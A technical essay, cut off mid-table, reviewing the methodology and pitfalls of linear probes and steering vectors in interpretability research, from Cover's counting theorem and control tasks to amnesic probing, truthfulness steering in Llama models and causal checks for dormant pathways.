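Suppose a researcher takes 1,000 activations with 4,096 coordinates and labels each one by tossing a coin. A probe fits these labels perfectly if w·h + b equals 1 for every head and −1 for every tail. This gives 1,000 linear equations in 4,097 unknowns. If the activations are in general position (roughly, if they don't line up in some special way), the equations have infinitely many solutions for any sequence of tosses, and these solutions fill a space of 3,097 dimensions. A perfect fit to the training examples is therefore no evidence of a concept, and it barely constrains the direction.

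Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 how many labellings a hyperplane can separate. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the number by adding one point at a time. Let C(p, N) be the number of separable labellings of p points in N dimensions, using hyperplanes through the origin. Each of them stays separable when a new point arrives, with the new point in at least one of the two classes. If a separating hyperplane can pass exactly through the new point, a tiny shift puts the point on either side, so that labelling counts twice. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point costs one dimension, so there are C(p, N − 1) such cases. This gives

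C(p + 1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N − 1),

and applying the rule repeatedly gives

C(p, N) = 2 × [(p−1 choose 0) + (p−1 choose 1) + … + (p−1 choose N−1)].

As long as p is no larger than N, this equals 2^p, the number of possible labellings. A bias acts as one extra dimension, so a probe on 4,096 coordinates can fit any labelling of up to 4,097 activations. For four points in a plane, N is 3 and the formula gives 14 of the 16 labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, the two labellings that a linear probe cannot fit put opposite corners in the same class. Black and white discs in Othello have this arrangement, so linear probes could not recover the colours.

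With N = 4,097, a hyperplane can separate exactly half of all labellings of 8,194 examples. It can separate nearly all labellings of 7,500 examples and almost none of 9,000. Many probing studies use far fewer examples than dimensions, which explains why Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues could separate all 148 of their concepts perfectly.

Testing on held-out data exposes this failure, because a probe trained on coin tosses gets only about half of the new examples right. But choosing the best of many layers can still inflate the accuracy. With 200 test examples, the accuracy of a probe that performs at chance has a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points, and the best of 80 such probes would typically reach 59 per cent if they were independent. Probes at neighbouring layers are not independent, so the real inflation is smaller. Choosing the layer on one set of examples and measuring accuracy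 on another avoids the problem. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) follows this procedure with 480 directions, computed from six datasets at 80 layers. It uses one benchmark to choose the best layer for each dataset, then runs further tests on the six chosen probes.

### What the probe learns by itself

Held-out examples can have a lot in common with the training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that use the activations of ELMo, a recurrent language model, to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags each word has. A probe might do well by memorizing a tag for each word, such as determiner for "the" and noun for "pizza", even if ELMo's activations encode no grammar. This would also work on held-out sentences, because they consist mostly of words seen in training.

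To measure this, Hewitt and Liang created a control task, in which they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can solve the task only by identifying the word from the activation and remembering its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
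|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large non-linear probe is only a tenth of a point more accurate than the linear probe on grammar, but more than 20 points more accurate on memorising random tags. On the harder task of finding the word on which each word depends grammatically, a probe of this kind scored slightly higher on random rules (93.0 per cent) than on real grammar (92.3 per cent). Linear probes are less prone to memorisation, but an ordinary one still gave the correct random tag for 71 per cent of the words in new sentences. Smaller probes were more selective and almost as accurate on parts of speech. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a probe, didn't reliably improve selectivity.

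Selectivity can also change the comparison between layers. Linear probes reached 97.2 per cent accuracy on ELMo's first layer, 96.6 on its second, and 96.3 on a recurrent network with random weights that received ELMo's word embeddings. The second layer was only 0.3 percentage points more accurate than the untrained network, but its selectivity was 31.4, compared with 26.0 for the first layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is harder to recover from the second layer, so a probe there has to rely more on what ELMo has learned about grammar.

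Other researchers accept the need for a control but dispute this one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task becomes trivial and unlike language, since the best strategy is pure memorisation. The control tag of "love" is the same everywhere, while its real tag depends on the sentence. It is also doubtful that the probe alone accounts for success on the control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) replaces the classifier with a prompt. This method got 74 per cent of the random tags right, which made it look like the least selective method, although a different test had suggested otherwise. The paper suggests this happened because activations can contain information about the tags even when the tags are random. An activation that identifies the word already determines its tag.

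*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers an alternative to accuracy: the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. A probe that memorises the labels requires many bits even when it is accurate.

A control is most useful when it tests for a particular shortcut. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained probes to predict whether an activation from a model's step-by-step solution would produce the right answer in another run. Activations from early in the solution succeeded more often, so the probes could have relied on position. To test this, the researchers shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position and trained control probes on the result, which could still use position. They compared the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random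 positive example above a random negative one. The real probes beat the controls in all 50 cases at their main layers, by an average of 0.28 in Llama and 0.26 in Qwen, so position cannot explain the whole result.

None of these controls shows that the probe has found the intended concept. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property", a stronger claim than Hewitt and Liang make. If the positive reviews in a dataset are mostly of comedies, a probe that detects comedy will do well on the real sentiment labels and badly on random ones, so it will have high selectivity without detecting sentiment.

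### Networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found regions whose activity apparently predicted the emotions shown. They had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar experiment on the transformer BERT with random weights. A simple probe using activations averaged over each of 300 film-review sentences still predicted sentiment with nontrivial accuracy on held-out data.

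A model with random weights still preserves information about the words in its input. Even a random embedding gives "awful" its own vector, which contributes to the sentence's average whenever the word appears. A linear probe on these averages can therefore work by counting words. Deeper layers mix the vectors in more complicated ways, but they can still preserve much of the information in the input.

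Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, give a more general argument. Imagine a network in which each unit computes a random function of the input, such as the cosine of a randomly weighted sum. If a quantity z depends smoothly enough on the input, we can write it as a weighted average over all the random functions that a unit might have computed. A network with d units contains a sample of d of these functions. Applying the same weights to the sample gives an estimate of z, much as a poll estimates the average of a population, and this estimate is linear in the activations. Averaged over random networks, its mean squared error is at most

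K²R²/d,

where K is the largest output a unit can have and R measures how complicated z is as a function of the input. With enough units a linear probe recovers z as accurately as one likes, although the network has learned nothing about it. For a concept such as sarcasm R could be enormous, so the theorem doesn't mean that random networks of practical size reveal everything. How much they reveal is an empirical question.

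Kutluozen and colleagues describe two kinds of network in which a linear probe can be accurate. In one, which they call a linear world model, the quantities of interest account for most of the variation in the activations. In the other, the activations are a large, nonlinear expansion of the input, and those quantities are only some of the many things a linear probe could extract. They propose three measures to distinguish the two.

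Reverse predictivity is the share of the activations' variance explained by a linear map from z, whereas a probe predicts z from the activations. Suppose two coordinates of an activation equal the two independent quantities in z, and the other 998 have the same variance but are unrelated to z. A linear probe can then predict z perfectly, but z explains only 2/1,000 of the activations' variance. Since r independent quantities can explain at most the variance in the r leading principal components, Kutluozen and colleagues also divide the explained variance by this maximum, the ceiling.

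Spectral concentration uses the same r components, rescaled to equal variance. It is the average share of each component's variance that is a linear function of the quantities. A high value means that the main directions of variation correspond to what the researcher is probing for. The remaining measure, transfer, is the performance of a probe trained under one condition and tested under another.

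Kutluozen and colleagues tested the measures in a simulation where the answer is known. The inputs were points in a square, passed through 256 fixed random cosines and then through a network of up to 1,024 units. The network's weights were either left random or trained so that a linear readout recovered the point's two coordinates. At full width, the forward prediction explained nearly all the variance (R² = 1.00) for both random and trained networks. The reverse R² was about 0.2 for the random network, 0.78 for a network trained without weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and 0.99 for one trained with it. Weight decay probably raised the reverse R² because extracting the coordinates from a low-variance direction requires large readout weights, which the penalty discourages.

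Spectral concentration distinguished random from trained networks less clearly. With random weights, it rose from 0.16 at 4 units to 0.71 at 1,024, compared with nearly 1 for the trained networks. At large widths, probes trained on points in the middle of the square also transferred to points near the corners almost as well in the random network as in the trained ones.

The main experiments used six pretrained vision transformers and computer-drawn scenes containing four people and two animals. Twelve numbers describe their positions, and the scenes come in two visual styles with the same layout. The results for DINOv3-B/16, one of the six models, are typical.

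| Measure | Pretrained | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Forward R² | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Reverse R² | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Reverse R² as a share of the ceiling | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Correlation after transfer to the other style | 0.46 | 0.10 |

Training clearly adds structure, and the reverse scores show this more clearly than the forward ones. But the positions account for less than a third of the variance they could. From the smallest DINOv3 model to the largest, forward R² rose from 0.86 to 0.91 while reverse R² fell from 0.26 to 0.17, so the positions became easier to decode while accounting for a smaller share of the representation. On photographs of faces with 40 labelled attributes, pretrained models reached 28 to 36 per cent of the ceiling and random ones 7 to 11 per cent.

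The comparison can reverse on simpler images. For pictures of a single coloured shape, pretrained and random DINOv3 models both had a forward R² of 0.96, but the random model had a reverse R² of 0.67, compared with 0.11 for the pretrained one. A random network stays close to its input, and the object's size and colour account for most of the variation between pixels in such pictures, so a high score doesn't prove that a network has learned anything.

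A low score doesn't rule out a faithful representation either, because the scores measure only linear relationships and a model can encode a quantity accurately along a curve. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle, the reverse R² is only 0.33 when the days are numbered 1 to 7, but 1 when each day is described by the cosine and sine of its angle. In Kutluozen and colleagues' experiments on simple images, changing how the factors were encoded also reversed the comparison in two of six cases. They note that the measures undervalue concepts on low-variance or overlapping directions as well. Language models presumably have thousands of such concepts, and we shouldn't expect any one of them to explain much of the variance in the residual stream. The experiments covered only vision models, so the argument about random features is more directly relevant to language models than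 the scores are.

Every probe therefore needs an untrained model as a baseline, and the comparison has to be fair. The random DINOv3 model's activations varied much less than the pretrained model's, so a fixed penalty constrained its probe more strongly. Its forward R² was 0.33 under that penalty, but 0.66 when Kutluozen and colleagues chose the penalty separately. "The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability" recommends further baselines, including models with only some blocks randomised and partly trained checkpoints, to help find where the decodable information comes from. Beating these baselines shows that training made the label easier to decode. It doesn't show that the probe responds to the concept rather than to something that accompanies it, or that the network computes the concept, which can't be shown without intervening on the activations.

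### Labels that accompany something else

If most photographs of horses show a pasture, a pasture detector will also find horses in new photographs. Testing on held-out photographs from the same source will not reveal this problem, and collecting more data from that source will not help, because horses and pastures are just as strongly correlated there.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues looked for this failure in probes of ResNet50, an image classifier. For each concept, they trained an ordinary probe and collected 50 images that it misclassified as containing the concept, such as pictures without horses for the horse probe. They then trained a second probe with these false positives as its positive examples. Although none of those examples contained the concept, the second probe detected it with an average accuracy of 74 per cent, compared with 81 per cent for the ordinary probe. The weight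 vectors of the two probes had a mean cosine similarity of 0.62, while the vectors for sink and toilet, which appear in similar rooms, had a similarity of 0.44.

They conclude that much of the ordinary probe's accuracy comes from spurious correlations. The experiment alone doesn't quite establish this. The images were selected using the ordinary probe, so they all lie on the positive side of its boundary, and a second probe trained to find them will tend to learn a similar vector. This could happen even if the first probe's direction were correct and its mistakes were due to noise.

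Replacing the backgrounds is a better test. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues put the object in front of a random scene, so that its usual surroundings no longer helped, and called accuracy on these images hard accuracy. They also calculated a segmentation score, the share of the positive contributions to the probe score that comes from inside the object's outline. They trained some probes directly on these outlines, which encouraged high scores at positions the object covered and low scores elsewhere.

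| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 83% | 55% | 0.16 |
| Difference in means | 80% | 54% | 0.14 |
| Trained on outlines | 63% | 59% | 0.23 |
| Logistic regression, same weights at every position | 85% | 57% | 0.19 |
| Trained on outlines, same weights at every position | 73% | 61% | 0.23 |

The ordinary logistic probe is 83 per cent accurate on normal images and 55 per cent accurate when the background changes, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The probe with the lowest accuracy on normal images, which was trained on outlines, loses 4 points when the background changes and then scores higher than the logistic probe. So someone who chose among these probes by their accuracy on normal images would reject the ones that depend most on the object itself. Pasted objects look unnatural, which may explain some of the drop, but the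 probes trained on outlines were tested on the same pictures.

Another measure, robustness, uses the shift in an image's activation after a change that leaves the concept in place, such as flipping the picture or adding noise. It is 1 minus the average absolute cosine similarity between this shift and the probe's weight vector. Nearly every probe scored above 0.9. A random direction would also score close to 1, because it would be nearly perpendicular to the shift, so the high scores are weaker evidence than they appear.

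More training images improved both kinds of accuracy for logistic regression but not for the difference in means. If 99 of 100 horses stand on grass, the hundredth barely changes the average, but logistic regression can adjust its boundary to fit that horse. This gives logistic regression an advantage over the difference in means if the training data contain enough exceptions.

### Baselines for text and matched pairs

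Researchers can check how well the words alone predict the label. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), which uses probes to detect unsafe prompts, compares them with four baselines that use only the prompt. Three are logistic regressions, like the probe, based on counts of words, of words and adjacent pairs, and of sequences of three to five characters. The counts give less weight to items that occur in most prompts. The fourth baseline uses only the prompt's length. *Represented but misread* (2026), which probes for authorship, adds 14 surface statistics, such as sentence length and punctuation, and a probe on the average input embedding, taken before the network has processed anything.

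If a classifier that uses only word counts matches the probe's accuracy, that accuracy is no evidence that the model has computed the concept. The model may still have computed it, since two methods can reach the same answers for different reasons. A probe that beats the word-count classifier uses information that the counts lack, but this could be information about a correlated property, such as formality, that word counts alone can't detect. A baseline can also be too strong to be informative. A model's information about a text's label comes from the text and the model's training, so a sufficiently capable text classifier could match any probe by computing the concept itself.

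A researcher who builds the dataset can reduce the correlation between the concept and other features by using matched pairs, in which each positive example has a negative partner that differs, as far as possible, only in the concept. "The service was excellent" and "The service was terrible" have the same subject, length and grammar, so a probe can't use these to separate them. The pairs should use many different words, or the probe may learn "excellent" instead of approval. "Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models" takes its activations from contrasting answers to the same question. If the positive answer is always (A) and the negative answer is always (B), the difference in means also includes the difference between the letters, so half of the pairs should swap them.

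Matching removes only the differences the researcher has thought of, and some differences cannot be removed. An English sentence and its French translation can have the same subject and tone, but the French version contains different tokens, usually has more accents and is often longer. A probe trained on such pairs might detect any of these properties. Testing it on French text without accents would show whether it relies on accents, but each of the other properties needs its own test.

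## Whether the model uses the direction

Matched pairs and baselines help establish what a probe responds to, but they don't alter the model's computation. Testing whether the model relies on a direction requires an intervention that either removes the direction or adds it.

Removing the direction from a model's activations tests whether the output depends on anything that lies along it. If the output gets worse, the model was using something there, though perhaps not the concept. If the output stays the same, the model may not use the concept, or it may also represent the concept elsewhere. Adding the direction tests whether changes along it affect later layers. If adding the "French" direction makes a model write French, later layers can turn that change into French words, but they may not do so when the model processes ordinary French text.

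### Removing grammar from BERT

To remove a direction w from an activation h, one subtracts the part of h that lies along it:

h′ = h − (w·h / |w|²) w.

For example, if w = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (3, 1), their dot product is 2.6. Removing the component of h along w gives h′ = (1.44, −1.08), whose dot product with w is zero. After the same removal, every activation gets the same probe score. A new probe may still find the concept along another direction, so removing one direction is usually not enough to erase the concept.

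In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) therefore repeated the step. They kept training a probe and removing its directions until a new probe was at most one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common label. They did this to the final activations of BERT, a transformer that predicts words from the text on both sides, and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Because any damage to an activation might hurt prediction, they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. Before any removal, BERT's accuracy was 94 per cent.

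| Property removed | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
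| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes identify the start of a phrase far more accurately than guessing, which is right 59 per cent of the time, but removing that information from BERT slightly improves its word prediction. Part of speech is about as easy to decode, and removing it makes word prediction much worse. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the loss in word prediction, although six is a small number for such a test.

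The result for grammatical relations is much weaker than it looks, because removing 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional activations leaves very little information of any kind, and removing random directions did almost as much damage. The phrase result also depends on the task. In these runs, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the word was hidden, accuracy started at 58 per cent, and removing the directions for phrase starts and ends lowered it by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random directions. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers, in which case the information can still be decoded from the final layer only because nothing has erased it.

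Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025), in *Line of Sight*, found similar leftover information using a removal method that doesn't require a probe. They studied LLaVA-NeXT, a language model that also accepts images, and could decode what an image showed from activations throughout the model. They then set the activations at all the image positions to zero, one layer at a time. In early layers this ruined the model's description of the image, but after layer 12 it barely affected the description's coherence, apparently because the model had already copied what it needed to the text positions. Coherence is a lenient measure, since a fluent description can be wrong, but steering at the image positions also became less effective in later layers.

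### Removing too much and too little

Amnesic probing assumes that the probe's directions contain the concept and little else. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this assumption can fail even when the concept has its own coordinate that separates the examples perfectly. The probe may still use other coordinates, because they can widen the gap between the two classes.

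Suppose the first coordinate of an activation represents a person's profession and the second represents gender. The probe's training set has two examples labelled as women, (1, 1) and (−1, 3), and two labelled as men, (−1, −1) and (1, −3). The second coordinate alone classifies every example correctly, with the closest examples at a distance of 1 from the boundary. But a probe that weights both coordinates equally keeps every example at least 1.41 from its boundary. This is the widest possible margin, so unregularised logistic regression approaches this solution, and the resulting "gender" direction depends as much on profession as on gender.

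Removing the direction (1, 1) from an activation (p, g), where p is profession and g is gender, leaves ((p − g)/2, (g − p)/2). A classifier that predicted profession from the first coordinate used to ignore gender but now depends on it. For example, two people with a profession value of 1 and gender values of 1 and −3 now have first coordinates of 0 and 2. Gender also remains partly decodable, so the procedure trains a second probe. All the activations now lie on one line, so removing the second probe's direction sets them all to zero.

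Kumar and colleagues tested this on classifiers that they had trained not to use a concept, by giving them only examples in which the concept had the same value. One classifier judged whether two sentences contradict each other, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". Two others classified tweets, with the author's gender or race as the concept. Removing a concept that a classifier doesn't use should not affect its accuracy, but whenever the concept correlated with the task in the probe's data, removal reduced the contradiction classifier to guessing and the tweet classifiers to below 60 per cent accuracy. Someone using amnesic probing would have concluded that all three classifiers used the concept.

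Stopping the removal early doesn't solve the problem. In an artificial task where the label and the concept agreed in 80 per cent of examples, Kumar and colleagues stopped when task accuracy first fell. By then, changing the concept in the text altered the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal began.

Elazar and colleagues ran a second control that partly answers this objection. After removing a property, they gave BERT's output layer the correct value of that property and retrained it. Word accuracy returned to within two points of the original, or above it, for everything except grammatical relations, which recovered only to 74 per cent. If the removal had destroyed much unrelated information, supplying one property should not have been enough to restore accuracy. But retraining can also repair other damage, so the control is not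 decisive. The criticism applies less to the finding about phrase boundaries, because removing too much would make a property look more important, and these properties looked unimportant.

### Three directions for truthfulness

Researchers who add a vector do not need to check whether any of the concept is left over, but they must choose which vector to add. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, compared several vectors for the same concept. They used LLaMA-7B, an open-weights model from Meta, and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They trained a probe on each attention head's output to tell true answers from false ones. The best probe was 83.3 per cent accurate on held-out answers. A second probe on the same head, restricted to directions perpendicular to the first probe's, still beat chance, so removing the first direction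 would not have removed the concept.

They then chose the heads with the most accurate probes and shifted those heads' outputs along a direction while the model wrote its answers. The directions they tested included the probe's weight vector, the difference in means, and one from contrast-consistent search, which looks for a direction that separates paired true and false answers without labels showing which is which. Each shift was α standard deviations of the head's activations along the direction, and they found the best α separately for each kind of direction.

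| Direction | α | True and informative | True | Multiple choice | Cross-entropy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.5% | 31.6% | 25.7% | 2.16 | 0 |
| Random | 20 | 31.2% | 32.3% | 25.8% | 2.19 | 0.02 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 5 | 33.4% | 34.7% | 26.2% | 2.21 | 0.06 |
| Probe weights | 15 | 34.8% | 36.3% | 27.0% | 2.21 | 0.06 |
| Difference in means | 20 | 42.3% | 45.1% | 28.8% | 2.41 | 0.27 |

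The main score multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones, so a model that replies "I have no comment" to everything scores poorly. The difference in means raised this score by 11.8 points and the probe's weights raised it by 4.3, although the weights were fitted to separate exactly these answers. The last two columns measure side effects on ordinary web text, namely the model's loss in predicting the next token and how far its predictions moved from the original ones. The difference in means changed the model more by both measures.

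Part of the gap may arise because the strength of each intervention is measured in standard deviations along its direction. Since w = S⁻¹m, a probe gives low weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot for other reasons, so a standard deviation along w tends to be a short distance. Fifteen standard deviations along w may therefore move the activations much less than twenty along the difference in means. But Li and colleagues searched for the best strength for each direction, and a larger α along w evidently didn't produce better answers.

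### True and false statements

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, compared the same two kinds of vector on simpler material. They wrote sets of statements that are plainly true or false, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan", "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'" and "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", along with versions containing "not", "and" or "or". They also used three sets from other researchers, which were more varied. Another set, called "likely", contained text that states no facts and ends with either the most probable or the hundredth most probable next token. They tested Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

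Marks and Tegmark explain why logistic regression might miss the direction of truth even when the model has one. Their argument is close to Haufe and colleagues' argument about filters and patterns. Suppose truth lies along t = (1, 0), and an unrelated feature varies widely along f = (0.6, 0.8). The difference in means still points along t, but logistic regression gives w = (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to f and 37 degrees from t. They therefore correct the difference in means for this interference when classifying the kinds of statements they trained on, but leave it uncorrected for new kinds and for steering.

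In the two larger models, both methods classified new kinds of statement about equally well. With either method, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers were more than 95 per cent accurate on the Spanish translations. Probes trained on the "likely" set did well where true statements were also probable ones, as with the translations, but worse than chance on some sets where they were not. For example, the model assigns the highest probability to the false ending "France" after "The city of Paris is not in".

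To choose where to intervene, they first ran the 13B model on a prompt ending in a false statement about Chicago and copied in activations, one at a time, from a run in which "Toronto" made the statement true. Activations at the end of the statement, over its last word and full stop, had a strong effect on the model's verdict. They then added or subtracted the probe directions there, while the model labelled Spanish translations as TRUE or FALSE after two solved examples. Let D be the average probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE. For false statements the effect is

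(D after the push − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements).

A value of 0 means the push had no effect, and 1 means the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it did true ones. If D were −0.8 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, a push that raised it from −0.8 to 0.4 would score 0.75. In each cell below, the first number is for logistic regression and the second is for the difference in means.

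| Training statements | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 / 0.77 | 0.19 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.58 | 0.99 / 0.89 |
| Cities, with and without "not" | 0.33 / 0.85 | 0.52 / 0.97 | 0.61 / 0.81 | 1.00 / 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28 / 0.71 | 0.27 / 0.79 | 0.61 / 0.67 | 0.96 / 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 / 0.26 | 0.13 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 0.66 | 1.02 / 1.03 |
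| "Likely" text | 0.05 / 0.70 | 0.08 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.68 | 0.46 / 0.27 |

In the 13B model, the difference in means outperforms logistic regression in every comparison, usually by a wide margin, although the two kinds of probe classify the translations about equally well. In the 70B model, the margins are small, and logistic regression does better in two of the eight comparisons that use true and false statements.

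Some of the gap in the 13B model may come from how Marks and Tegmark set the size of the push. They scaled each vector so that adding it to the average false statement raises its probe score to that of the average true one. If m is the difference between the true and false means and φ is the angle between m and w, the push along w covers only cos²φ of the distance along m. At 37 degrees that is 64 per cent. At a cosine of 0.30, the median that Mehrafarin and Konstas measured in their Llama probes, it is 9 per cent, so the activation barely moves along m even though its probe score changes fully from false to true.

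The last row of the table is the hardest to reconcile with identifying a direction by its effects. The difference in means from the "likely" set is a poor detector of truth, but in the 13B model it steers the TRUE and FALSE answers about as well as some directions trained on truth. Marks and Tegmark suspect this is because true translations are nearly always also probable text, with a correlation of 0.95. They also can't explain why adding "smaller than" statements to the training data made the probes more accurate on translations but worse at steering in the 13B model.

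Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect with *MURANO*, a software package for such experiments. They repeated the intervention using the difference in means from the statements about cities with and without "not", and obtained 0.88 for false statements and 0.98 for true ones, compared with the original 0.85 and 0.97. They used the same model and statements, so this confirms the original measurement but does not show how far the effect extends to other models.

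### Detection and steering on many concepts

Truth may be an unusual concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) scores the same methods on detection and steering across many concepts. It uses 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, open-weights models from Google. For every concept, another language model wrote 72 responses that included it, and 72 ordinary responses served as negative examples. The detection test adds harder negatives, which use related words in a different sense.

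To evaluate steering, a language model scores each response 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria: whether it includes the concept, follows the user's instruction and reads fluently. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a 0 on any criterion makes the final score 0. A vector therefore scores 0 on a response that is full of mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge but ignores the user's question.

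The difference in means was among the best methods for detection. For steering, asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than every method that changes activations, and fine-tuning came second. The only activation method that was competitive with these two was a new one, which trains a single vector both to detect the concept and to make the desired responses more probable. One direction can therefore serve both purposes fairly well, but it has to be trained for both, and an ordinary probe is trained only for detection.

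Vectors from sparse autoencoders did badly on both tests. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebut this result. When they used labelled data to choose and name the autoencoder's vectors, steering performed nearly as well as a standard form of fine-tuning. A poor steering score may therefore result from a badly chosen vector, so it is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the concept.

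Steering also fails for some concepts and inputs. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, examined 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, using Llama 2 7B Chat. Each steering vector was the difference between the activations for two opposite answers to a question, averaged over many questions. Steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed in similar directions, and when the activations for the two kinds of answer were well separated along the steering vector. If half of the differences were (1, 0) and half were (0, 1), the average would be 45 degrees from each of them and would fit none of the questions well. Braun concludes that steering fails when a single direction is a poor approximation to how the model represents the behaviour.

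Braun also varied the wording of the prompts that produced the vectors. Different wordings gave vectors that pointed in clearly different directions but steered the model about equally well. Steering well therefore doesn't show that a particular vector is the direction the model itself uses.

### Why successful steering is weak evidence

A probe's weight vector w will often steer a model even if the model doesn't use that direction for the concept, because a push along w is usually also a push along m, the difference in means. In the example with truth along t and another feature along f, adding w = (0.8, −0.6) is the same as adding 1.25t and subtracting 0.75f. The first part may make the output more "true", while the second changes something else. A large enough push along almost any vector with some component along the concept could have a visible effect.

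Large pushes can also take activations outside the range that later layers normally receive. Pushing along a probe's weights makes this more likely, because the weights are often large for coordinates that hardly vary. Suppose one coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 and the concept shifts it by 1, while another, uncorrelated with the first, has a standard deviation of 0.1 and a shift of 0.02. The formula for w gives weights of 1 and 2. If we scale the push as Marks and Tegmark do, it moves the first coordinate by 0.21, about a fifth of its normal shift, and the second by 0.42, more than four of its standard deviations. The later layers may then respond in ways that have little to do with how they process ordinary text.

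Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that even a modest edit along a direction can be misleading. The edit can activate what they call a dormant pathway, which plays no part in how the model normally handles a concept, and so make the model behave as if the concept had changed.

Editing an activation along a direction can change the output, making the model appear to use that direction, even if the unedited model never does. In the simplest example, the activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but later layers ignore it. The second strongly affects the output, but it is 0 for every real input. The direction v = (1, 1)/√2 detects the concept perfectly because of the first coordinate. If an input without the concept, (−1, 0), is moved along v until its projection onto v matches that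 of an input with the concept, (1, 0), the result is (0, 1). The output changes because the second coordinate is no longer 0.

Removing v turns (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.5), which changes the second coordinate and therefore the output, so this test doesn't expose the error. A better check is to replace the entire activation with the one from the other input. Going from (−1, 0) to (1, 0) changes only the first coordinate, which later layers ignore, so the output stays the same. When an edit along one direction has a larger effect than replacing the entire activation, the edit has probably created a state that the model doesn't reach by itself.

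Marks and Tegmark's experiment passes a version of this check, because copying whole activations from the Toronto run also changed the model's answer. The edits to Othello-GPT made its predicted moves match the legal moves on one particular altered board, and a dormant pathway is unlikely to produce such a specific result by accident. Makelov and colleagues themselves accept that edits along a direction can be informative if other evidence supports them.

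### A toxicity score and the next word

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, reversed the usual test by removing the internal causes of a probe's score and checking whether the output changed. Their "probe" was a difference-in-means direction, so the result isn't direct evidence about fitted weights. They replaced the feed-forward sublayers of Gemma-2-2B with transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but approximate a sublayer's output instead of reconstructing an activation. This let them trace how much each dictionary entry, or feature, contributed to a chosen number later in the network.

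For each prompt, they traced two numbers, the probe score and the logit of the most probable next token, and kept the features that contributed most to each. They then removed either the features that appeared in only one of the two sets or those that appeared in both.

| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | – | 41.9 | – |
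| Only those behind the probe score | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only those behind the next token | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| Those behind both | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

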